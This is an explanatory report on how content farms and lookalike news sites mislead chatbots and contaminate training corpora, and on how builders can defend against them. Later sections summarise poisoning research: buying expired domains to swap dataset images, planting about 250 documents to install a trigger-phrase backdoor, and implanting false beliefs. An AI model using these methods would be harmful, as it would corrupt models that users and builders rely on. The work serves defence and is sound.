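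An operator of lookalike sites needs a majority only among the sources that cover the subject. If two newspapers follow a House race, three lookalike sites are enough to outnumber them.

Grouping the sites before the opening vote fixes this. The lies then lose four to one, and the operator's score falls to 90%. Partial grouping can also work. If the system recognises only three of the five sites as connected, the operator loses by three votes to four. If it connects only two, the vote is a tie. Hwang and colleagues let whoever uses the method define a source, so treating an operator as one source needs no change to the mathematics.

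### Teaching a model to use labels

Models from 2023 made little use of notes about their sources. Pan and colleagues tried to train models to use such notes, with a method they called credibility-aware generation. They assembled about 15,000 practice questions with documents marked as high, medium or low in credibility, had GPT-3.5 write explanations that used these ratings to reach the right answer, and fine-tuned small models on this data.

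The most relevant test used 480 four-option news quiz questions. Language models wrote fake articles supporting wrong options, so that three of every four articles were false. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Model | No labels | With labels | With labels, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 18% | 21% | 44% |
| Mistral (7 billion parameters) | 20% | 32% | 61% |
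| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 23% | 41% | not trained |

Without labels, every model did worse than guessing at random. The labels were also perfectly accurate, since the researchers had made the fake articles themselves and labeled them low. A model that relied on the labels could have answered nearly every question correctly, so the trained model's score of 61% shows that even it did not use many of them. Tests by Shao and colleagues showed that newer models need less help.

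Pan and colleagues also argue for labeling low-credibility documents instead of discarding them, because a crude label will sometimes be wrong about a useful document. Their trained model did better than other models that weren't given those documents. But the other models also lacked the training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discarding. The CONFACT results are better evidence for the same advice.

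### Audits of chatbots and AI search

None of these experiments measured what commercial chatbots do. Several audits have, and at first sight their results conflict.

NewsGuard has published the longest series of tests of whether chatbots repeat false news. In 2024, it tested ten chatbots on false stories from 167 fake local news sites created by John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who had fled to Moscow. The chatbots repeated the stories in a third of their answers. NewsGuard's August 2025 audit covered false claims in the news more broadly, using neutral questions, leading questions and prompts meant to get round the chatbots' safeguards. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that the share of answers containing false claims had risen from 18% to 35% in a year.

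Much of that rise came from chatbots that had stopped refusing to answer. According to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, they refused 31% of the prompts in August 2024 and none in August 2025, by which time they were searching the live web. If the answers not counted as false were correct, correct answers rose by 14 points, from 51% to 65%, while falsehoods rose by 17. The models had also changed, but on these contested subjects, answering every prompt seems to have added slightly more false answers than correct ones.

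NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found better results. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that had spread since December 2025 and served Russia, China or Iran. The researchers wrote a neutral question and a leading question about each narrative and asked six chatbots both in mid-July. NPR judged the answers itself. On average, the chatbots debunked the false claim about three-quarters of the time.

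NPR also ran the questions through four search engines. A search failed if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood, and a chatbot failed if nothing in its answer challenged it. Chatbots failed less often than search engines. The AI-written summaries above search results failed more often, although they too debunked a majority of the claims. The chatbots' advantage looks real because the standard for search was generous. One accurate link was enough, even if a reader would have clicked on another. However, one of the four engines was Russia's Yandex, which may have made the average search result worse. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many supposed failures included useful context and links.

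A much worse figure came in September 2026. NewsGuard's analysts had asked seven chatbots about American elections, with prompts involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites that resemble local news outlets. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one of these sites. In 7.7% of all answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the answer itself. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning sites in 11.9%, though the progressive networks had published far more often in that period.

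#### Why the results differ

The July test counted how often a chatbot accepted a falsehood, while the September test counted how often it cited a certain kind of site. Lookalike sites often publish true but one-sided stories, which may contain nothing for a chatbot to debunk. The topics also differ in how many other sources cover them. A claim about a bombed monastery in Ukraine attracts reporters and fact-checkers from many more countries than a House race in southwest Michigan does.

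In a working paper described by NPR, Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich found evidence for this second explanation. AI tools presented inaccurate information more often where questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones sparse. A July 2026 NewsGuard audit, *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), is consistent with this. It tested 11 AI tools on ten pro-China claims, which the tools repeated 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. NewsGuard attributed the gap largely to the sources available in each language. The claims were the same in both languages, though the models' skill in each may differ.

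In NPR's data, failures by Anthropic's Claude may also be linked to source quality. State-aligned sites appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones. These sites may have misled Claude, or they may be more common on subjects where good sources are rare.

Citing good sources and giving correct facts are also separate abilities. In October the Dewey Square Group, working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, tested seven AI products on real voters' questions. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and that 5.9% contained errors that could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. Three chatbots rank in the opposite order in these figures and in NewsGuard's.

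| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan lookalike | Voting answers wrong or outdated |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 71% | about 10% |
| Copilot | 54% | about 25% |
| Claude | 50% | about 33% |

NewsGuard calculated its percentages from 24 answers per chatbot, so Copilot and Claude differ by a single answer. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the voting findings. Even if a company fixed its chatbot's sources, the chatbot could still give out last year's registration deadline.

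#### How far to trust the auditor

Since May 2026, NewsGuard's browser extension, which costs $4.95 a month, has displayed the company's ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, so NewsGuard benefits when chatbots look careless about sources. NewsGuard also built its September prompts around sites it had chosen, so the 48.2% figure measures how chatbots handled those subjects, not how often an ordinary voter comes across such a site.

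The voting study is better designed to answer that question. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that the study found significant gaps between answers to questions in English and in Spanish. It had collected 151,872 answers to common questions across closely fought races, with 1,571,181 citations, or about ten per answer. Publishing the share of those citations that lead to sites under a year old would show how much new sites matter in practice.

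The groups do agree that chatbots now search widely and cite what they find. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reported that four chatbots cited state-controlled media in 35% of their answers about foreign policy. NPR found that AI answers mostly cite state-controlled media about as often as search engines link to them.

### What the reader sees

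Describing a cited site as partisan is the easiest of the four tools to add, but only one of the 168 answers in NewsGuard's September audit did so.

The placement of a warning about a doubtful claim matters. When NPR's researchers asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it. Only in the sixth paragraph did Meta AI warn that no government had confirmed the figure. Wack doubted that a caveat below several repetitions of a falsehood protects anyone. ChatGPT did better on a petition in Taiwan, explaining that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts.

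There is little evidence on whether such notes help readers. The CONFACT researchers had four colleagues judge 20 claims with and without background on the sources, and they were about 50% accurate either way. The test was far too small to settle the matter, but it suggests that a rating alone won't help a reader who faces contradictory pages. A note probably works better when it gives a fact the reader can use, such as who pays for the site, and appears in the same sentence as the claim. An example is "According to the Kalamazoo Beacon, a five-week-old site that has only published stories about McCann," which takes a few seconds to read.

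A note about a source's reputation also doesn't make a claim reliable if the source doesn't contain that claim. NPR cites research from Washington University in St. Louis in which about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries had no support in the cited pages. Google replied that its summaries sometimes draw on several pages. Systems should check that a passage supports a claim before they attach the source's reputation to that claim.

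### Fresh news and probation

Probation works badly on subjects that only new sites cover, many of which are in local politics. AFP's *Phony 'news' portals surpass US newspaper sites, researchers say* (2024) reported that the United States had lost almost two-thirds of its newspaper journalists since 2005, and NewsGuard warned that partisan sites were filling the gap.

The Alaska Independent, one of two partisan publications aimed at Alaska's 2026 Senate race, registered its website on 30 May. The 58-day probation calculated earlier would have ended on 27 July, more than three months before the election. The 192-day version would have kept the site out until 8 December, after the election. Any probation long enough to do that would also have kept out an honest newsroom that opened in Alaska on the same day to cover the same race.

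The usual checks are also weakest during a breaking story. Hwang and colleagues tested their cross-checking method on real claims, using evidence from Google News. It correctly judged 95% and 93% of the claims by two politicians, but only 80% of the posts by an X account that shares breaking news, because fewer other sources had covered such recent events.

For these subjects, it is better to restrict new sites during probation than to exclude them, and the system can relax the limits for a particular page when its claims are supported. A new site's report could count as ordinary evidence if it links to a council document that contains the claim, or if a separate newsroom confirms it. An answer about a breaking story should also expire quickly, because more reporting arrives within hours, and the system should then search again instead of reusing the answer.

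A ranking that favours new pages favours whoever publishes fastest, which is usually a content farm. Pan and colleagues' rule helps because age can only lower a document's grade, so being new never makes up for a poor source. But the rule also marks down old pages whose facts haven't changed, so a system should apply it only to questions whose answers go out of date, such as who holds an office or when registration closes.

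### A rule for data voids

After grouping pages by operator and by original source, a system can recognise a data void when no remaining group has the label "good" for the claim in question. The following rule uses the labels from the combined score.

1. Look for primary records first, such as an election office's page, council minutes or a candidate's own site. A campaign site is partisan, but it is open about who is speaking.
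2. If only unknown sites cover the claim and a mistake would do little harm, report it as theirs. Give the site's name and age, and mention that nobody else has confirmed it.
3. If a mistake could do real harm, as with voting dates, medical advice or an accusation against a person, don't rely on unknown sites. Tell the reader that the system found no reliable source, and where to ask.
4. If only bad sites cover the claim, do the same, and warn the reader about them if the question mentions them.
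5. Never let the amount of coverage decide a comparison between people or products.

The harm in steps 2 and 3 can be roughly quantified. If a wrong answer does L times as much harm as a right one does good, the system should answer only when its chance of being right is above L/(L + 1). Suppose a new site has a 20% chance of being honest, and that honest sites are right 95% of the time and farms 70%. The site's claim then has a 75% chance of being right. That is enough for a question about a shop's opening hours, where L might be 1 and the threshold 50%. If a wrong voting deadline does ten times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 91%. Even if two such sites independently gave the same deadline, and it was as likely to be right as wrong before the system consulted them, its chance of being right would be 90%, just below the threshold.

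Step 5 would have changed ChatGPT's answer about affordability, which cited the Beacon and put Sean McCann first because of the detail in his published plan. Under the rule, the answer would take each candidate's position from that candidate's own site and voting record, and would add that the longest article came from a site that covers only one of them. The voter would get less of a ranking, because the original ranking had reflected how much each side had published.

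Companies have a reason not to follow such a rule, because a system that reports finding nothing appears to have failed. Some audits add to this incentive by counting refusals as failures. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, reported that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The main reason was that the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer. Counting those refusals as failures is a sensible way to measure censorship, because good sources on those subjects exist. In a data void, the same scoring penalizes systems for correctly declining to answer. An audit could avoid this by first checking whether a reliable source was available, and counting a refusal as a failure only if one was.

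The system should also keep a list of the data voids it meets, meaning questions people ask that only an unknown site answers. Raters can't examine every unknown site, but if they start with the sites that answer these questions, each rating will change far more answers than a rating of a site that competes with ten good newspapers.

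## Using reputation when choosing training data

The builders of a training set judge a site once for the life of a model, whereas a retrieval system evaluates it again for each question. Because the builders must judge billions of pages, they rely on automatic rules. Most of these rules score a page's text, and few depend on who published it.

### From the web to the training set

Many model builders start with Common Crawl, the public web archive used to make the CrediBench maps. According to a 2024 Mozilla Foundation report cited on Common Crawl's blog, 64% of the 47 language models studied had used a filtered version of the archive.

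Reputation already matters at the crawl. The archive's crawler gives priority to sites with high harmonic centrality, which measures how few links separate a site from the rest of the web. A site x scores

H(x) = sum of 1/d(y, x) over every other site y,

where d(y, x) is the number of links on the shortest path from y to x. A site with no incoming links scores 0.

Suppose 100 million sites can each reach an established newspaper in four links, which gives the newspaper a harmonic centrality score of 25 million. If the newspaper links to a new site, those sites can reach the new site in five links, so it scores about 20 million. A link farm of 1,000 fake sites would add at most 1,000 points. This fits Common Crawl's observation that spam affects harmonic centrality less than it affects other measures. But a single link from a well-connected site can greatly raise a new site's score, whether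 the site earned the link or bought it.

Sites can get into Common Crawl without a high score. In 2018 and 2019, it also found new pages by following links up to six steps from the homepages of the top 50 million hosts and domains. A high score also doesn't guarantee that many of a site's pages will be included. According to Common Crawl's statistics page, highly ranked sites tend to be underrepresented because the crawler obeys publishers' restrictions and tries not to overload their servers.

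Builders then discard most of what the crawler collected. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes in detail how the model's builders did this for English.

| Step | Documents left | What the step judges |
|---|---|---|
| Combine 104 crawls, up to the end of 2024 | 252.6 billion | |
| Apply a blocklist and simple text rules | 38.8 billion | Known spam and adult sites, length, symbols, repetition, language |
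| Remove duplicates | 9.7 billion | Whether the same text appears elsewhere |
| Sort by topic and quality, then sample | 3.15 billion | How closely the text resembles chosen examples |

Only the blocklist depends on the site, and it can't remove sites that nobody has listed yet. Other builders use similar lists. *CuraWeb* (2026) reports that a list of spam and adult sites removed 5.5% of the unique documents from twelve years of crawls. *From Data to Device* (2026), on a German-first model for phones, mentions a public list whose categories include phishing and fake news.

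The quality classifier is a program that learned from examples what a good page looks like. Olmo 3's builders took most of their good examples from collections of chatbot instructions and conversations, along with simple explanations from Reddit, and their bad ones from ordinary web pages. A high score therefore roughly means that a page reads like a helpful answer. This probably favours AI-written articles, especially those in question-and-answer form, like many in the midterm network, and may count against a plain report of a school board meeting.

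The score also determines how often a page appears in the training data. Olmo 3's developers divided the pages into 24 topics and each topic into 20 levels of quality. In their example, they discard the bottom 40% of a topic and repeat the top 5% seven times.

Removing duplicates can hurt the original publisher. From each group of near-identical pages, Olmo 3 keeps the one with the latest crawl date. If a content farm copies a newspaper's article and the crawler reaches the farm later, the newspaper's version is discarded in favor of the copy. Keeping the latest page makes sense when one site has several versions of it, since the latest may contain corrections. A better rule would keep the latest version from the site that published the text first.

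Newer corpora work in much the same way. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes applying text rules, then quality classifiers for English, science and code pages. For each of 100 languages, *Apertus 1.5* (2026) uses the 10% of documents that a classifier rates highest.

#### A corpus that checks publishers

The Latvian company Tilde came closer to judging publishers when it built a model for 34 European languages. It looked through the 300 most frequent domains in each language for poor sources, and also blocked sites that regulators, such as Latvia's media council, had banned for spreading propaganda or disinformation (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026, *TildeOpen LLM*).

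Pro-Russian propaganda remained, so they sorted the Russian text into 200 clusters and removed those whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents. A topic filter removes an exiled Russian newsroom's war reporting along with the propaganda, so the model probably lost honest accounts of the same events. Checking the most frequent domains removes too little, because a site with 16 stories will never be among them.

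### Filters that pass false text

Some opponents of AI run services that feed crawlers deliberately wrong text and code. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how public filtering pipelines handle this material. The researchers collected 2,000 responses from one service and had three people check a sample. In that sample, 66.5% of the code documents had at least one defect, such as broken logic.

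A standard pipeline for code accepted 93.6% of the service's code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. The results for text depended on the pipeline. One accepted 13.0% of the false text but only 0.3% of real technical documentation, which the false text imitates. Another accepted 50.8% of the false text and 55.3% of the documentation. The pipelines filtered documents by their form, and the errors in them made almost no difference to what was accepted.

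Tiny amounts of this material have reached real archives. Zhang and colleagues found 564 distinct documents in Common Crawl from three sites that serve generated text to crawlers, though only 14 came from the service that plants errors. In two crawls' worth of FineWeb, a published training corpus, they found one generated page among more than 443 million documents. Zhang and colleagues conclude that builders need to check either whether content is correct or where it came from, and the second takes far less work across billions of pages.

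### Buying a place in a dataset

An adversary can also take over a source that dataset builders already trust. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied image collections published as lists of web addresses and captions. People who use such a list download the images later, from whoever owns each address by then. An adversary who buys an expired domain on the list can therefore replace its images.

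The researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets and checked the prices of those for sale. For $60 a year or less, someone could have bought domains hosting at least 0.01% of each dataset. The researchers then bought six domains per dataset, served no images from them and logged the requests for a year. Over 800 dataset downloads in six months could have been tampered with.

The researchers replaced just 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in a local copy of one dataset and trained a model on the result. The model mislabelled a chosen image 60% of the time. Attacks meant to get an image wrongly classed as unsafe succeeded more than 90% of the time.

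They also looked for evidence that anyone had actually done this. They checked two datasets for domains with both new owners and changed images, and found no malicious cases. The search took place before 2023 and covered only images.

Six of the datasets now publish a digital fingerprint of each image, so users can reject any image that has changed. But honest sites also resize and re-encode their pictures. Of 2.9 million images still online from one 2018 dataset, only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprints, so a strict check would have rejected the other 62%.

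Text corpora built from Common Crawl are less exposed, because the archive stores each page as the crawler found it and a later buyer of the domain can't alter the stored copy. But the next crawl will collect the buyer's pages under the old name, and any trust that a corpus builder places in the name will then extend to those pages.

### The 250-document result

A common defence against content farms is to reduce their share of the corpus. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that this is enough. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

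Researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and only 0.00016% for the largest. Success depended on the number of documents and hardly at all on their share of the training text.

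Suppose a farm publishes 40 articles a day for six months, or about 7,300. Olmo 3's pipeline kept about one document in 80, and at that rate about 90 of the farm's articles would survive. An operator with three such farms would have about 270 pages in the corpus, more than the number that worked in the experiment. Giving high-scoring pages extra weight could make the problem worse, since the model would train on some of them several times.

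Excluding bad sites and capping pages per operator therefore protect better than lowering a farm's weight. A cap of 100 pages per unknown operator would limit the three farms to 100 pages in total, the number that failed, while a cap of 100 per site would allow 300. An honest newsroom publishing at the Kalamazoo Beacon's pace would take 31 weeks to reach the cap, and by then the system should know more about it.

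The figure of 100 isn't a safe limit for every attack. Souly and colleagues tested simple behaviours, mostly gibberish and switching from English to German, on models much smaller than today's leading ones. They also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch. Harder behaviours may need more documents, and training after pretraining may remove some behaviours.

#### Why a false belief is different

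A trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the training data, so no other text contradicts it. Accurate pages about a company or a candidate do contradict a false claim about them, so the claim's share of the coverage should matter more.

Training can also implant false beliefs. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) measured how strongly a model internally flags a statement as false. Models trained on one false fact each scored 0.006 on that fact and 0.324 on the false facts used to train the other models. *Believe It or Not* (2025) also found that training on false documents changed what models believed. Both papers used fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on selected text. False documents face much less competition in fine-tuning than in a full training corpus, so these results don't show how many false pages a farm would need in a full corpus to change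 a model's beliefs.

On a well-covered subject, accurate pages should limit the effect of 250 false ones, but an obscure subject may have too few accurate pages to do this. If the only pages about a city council candidate come from one operator, a handful of documents may be all the training set contains about that person. Capping the number of pages taken from that operator reduces the harm from this data void but doesn't add the missing information.

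### Marking where the text came from

Builders can also keep doubtful text and label it with its source. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) puts each page's domain name in front of its text for the first 90% of training. The last 10% uses plain text, so the finished model works without the labels.

Including web addresses in training data mainly makes training more efficient. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with full web addresses matched one trained without them after 60 billion words and word fragments instead of 100 billion. Adding quality scores or topics had no noticeable effect. That suggests an address gives the model useful information that a quality score doesn't.

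An older experiment on synthetic data, in *Physics of Language Models* (2024), supports the same conclusion. Seven-eighths of the training text was junk, which greatly reduced how many facts the model could store. Adding one special marker to every useful document recovered much of the loss. A domain name such as wikipedia.org could serve as this marker in a real corpus.

*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with metadata labels become worse at working out the context of a short prompt, presumably because the labels supplied that context during training.

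#### Whether models learn whom to trust

Faster training doesn't show that a model believes reliable sources more. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) directly tested whether models do, using facts about 4,000 famous people.

1. They gave each person a meaningless alias, and fine-tuned a model on questions and answers about the aliases.
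2. They added statements of who each alias was, marked with one of two random tags. Statements with one tag always agreed with the answers, and statements with the other never did.
3. They then trained the model on statements about new aliases, with no questions, and all of these statements were true.

The model absorbed more of the new statements with the reliable tag. Nothing in the last step rewarded this, so the model had learned from the earlier text which tag to rely on. The effect was small, grew with model size, and disappeared when the tags were unrelated to reliability.

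The most relevant result for new websites involves a third tag that the model had never seen. On one test, the model learned more from this tag than from the reliable one. The researchers couldn't explain this, and the order reversed when they trained on everything at once instead of in two steps. If real pretraining worked like the two-step version, a model could believe a domain that launched last month more readily than a newspaper with a good record.

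Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a model could learn to treat sources as reliable merely because they support one another, as when many pages repeat the same conspiracy theory. Any score based on agreement has this weakness. And if an operator buys the domain of a closed newspaper, the new pages will carry a tag that the model has already learned to treat as reliable.

Training can also produce very strong trust. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* trained models to accept anything inside a special tag. When the tag contained a false fact, the trained models still defended it after two rebuttals in 47% to 55% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model.

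Telling a model to distrust a document works much less well. *Believe It or Not* tested this by placing a notice before each document stating that it was false and written to mislead a language model. The models could recognise the notice when asked, but training on the documents still made them believe the claims. The notices weakened belief only in the most outlandish claims.

Models develop opinions about news outlets. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) finds that the views of eight news brands held by models that read images correlate with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, with some clear errors. It's uncertain where these opinions come from. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) counted how often each outlet's name appeared alongside the phrase "journalistic standards" in large corpora, and the counts did not match models' preferences.

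Recording a page's address during training therefore seems worthwhile, but it doesn't replace leaving out sites that the system has labelled bad.

### A procedure for new domains

1. Hold back every domain that is new to the crawl, or has a new operator, for at least one monthly crawl and preferably for six. Store its pages in the meantime.
2. Check ownership again just before assembling the corpus. Pages from before a change of hands can stay, while later ones start a new waiting period.
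3. Group sites by operator, using the shared traces described earlier. Cap each unknown operator at about 100 pages and never repeat those pages for extra weight.
4. Among copies, keep the version from the site that published the text first.
5. Record the address, capture date, operator, label and number of repeats for every document.

The late check in step 2 matters because domains can expire while a dataset is being assembled. Carlini and colleagues examined one image collection on the day of its release and found that 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that they could have bought for less than $1,000.

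The record in step 5 lets a builder remove a farm from the next corpus and estimate how much of its text the current model was trained on. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model whose builders are publishing every data source with its size and number of repeats. Most of those sources are whole collections, and finding a farm requires the same information for each site. At 50 bytes per document, records for Olmo 3's 9.7 billion pages would take about 0.5 terabytes, compared with 36.5 terabytes for the text.

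The waiting period in step 1 works because evidence accumulates while the pages sit in storage. In the earlier illustration, each farm has the same chance of being caught every day and goes undetected for 60 days on average, so about 61% of farms are still undetected after one monthly crawl and 5% after six months. If NewsGuard finds 500 farms a month, 5% is 25 a month, so the cap is still necessary.

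Even a short wait before using a snapshot can help with pages that volunteers correct. Carlini and colleagues found that malicious edits to Wikipedia can enter training data if they are in place when somebody takes a snapshot. Holding the English snapshot for a day instead of five minutes, then applying the volunteers' corrections, would raise the share of such edits caught from 50% to 90%.

### What a six-month delay costs

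If a company releases a model a year after its training data end and keeps it in service for another year, the newest facts from established sites are 18 months old on average when somebody asks about them. The newest facts that only new sites reported would be 24 months old. The chatbot can look up recent events, so the loss is mostly in background knowledge.

In practice the delay may matter less, because corpora are already old when builders use them. Olmo 3's web data end in December 2024, and its report appeared a year later. *EngGPT2* (March 2026) uses a multilingual corpus whose crawls stop in April 2024. If six months pass between the last crawl and the start of training, a builder can check the newest sites during that time without making the training data any older.

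Model builders can also go back and add missing pages later. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a Turkish model, added the recent months that the same multilingual corpus lacks, removing duplicates month by month. Without that work, a Turkish outlet that launched in mid-2024 would have been missing from the model's training data, though no one had judged it unreliable.

Small languages lose the most. The table compares the amounts of filtered text that Bergmanis and colleagues report for their corpus with six months' output from an honest newsroom that publishes ten stories a week and a farm that publishes 40 articles a day. It assumes 800 words and word fragments per article.

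| Language | Text in the corpus | Newsroom's output, as a share of it | Farm's output, as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latgalian (spoken in Latvia) | 10 million | 2% | 58% |
| Irish | 300 million | 0.07% | 2% |
| Latvian | 9.8 billion | 0.002% | 0.06% |
| English | 397 billion | 0.00005% | 0.001% |

Holding back one English newsroom makes no measurable difference to the model, but holding back one Latgalian newsroom withholds text equal to 2% of what the builders had in that language. Skipping the reputation check would still be worse, because a single content farm could add more than half as much text as the builders already had. Bergmanis and colleagues also had their model read text in the smallest languages more than twice to make up for the shortage, which would double a farm's influence too.

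Somebody who reads those languages should look at each new site and release the honest ones early. Very few news sites probably launch in Latgalian each year, so this would take a few days' work. The same person could check new local outlets in places with no other newspaper, where a model trained without the outlet's articles may have no recent information about the town.
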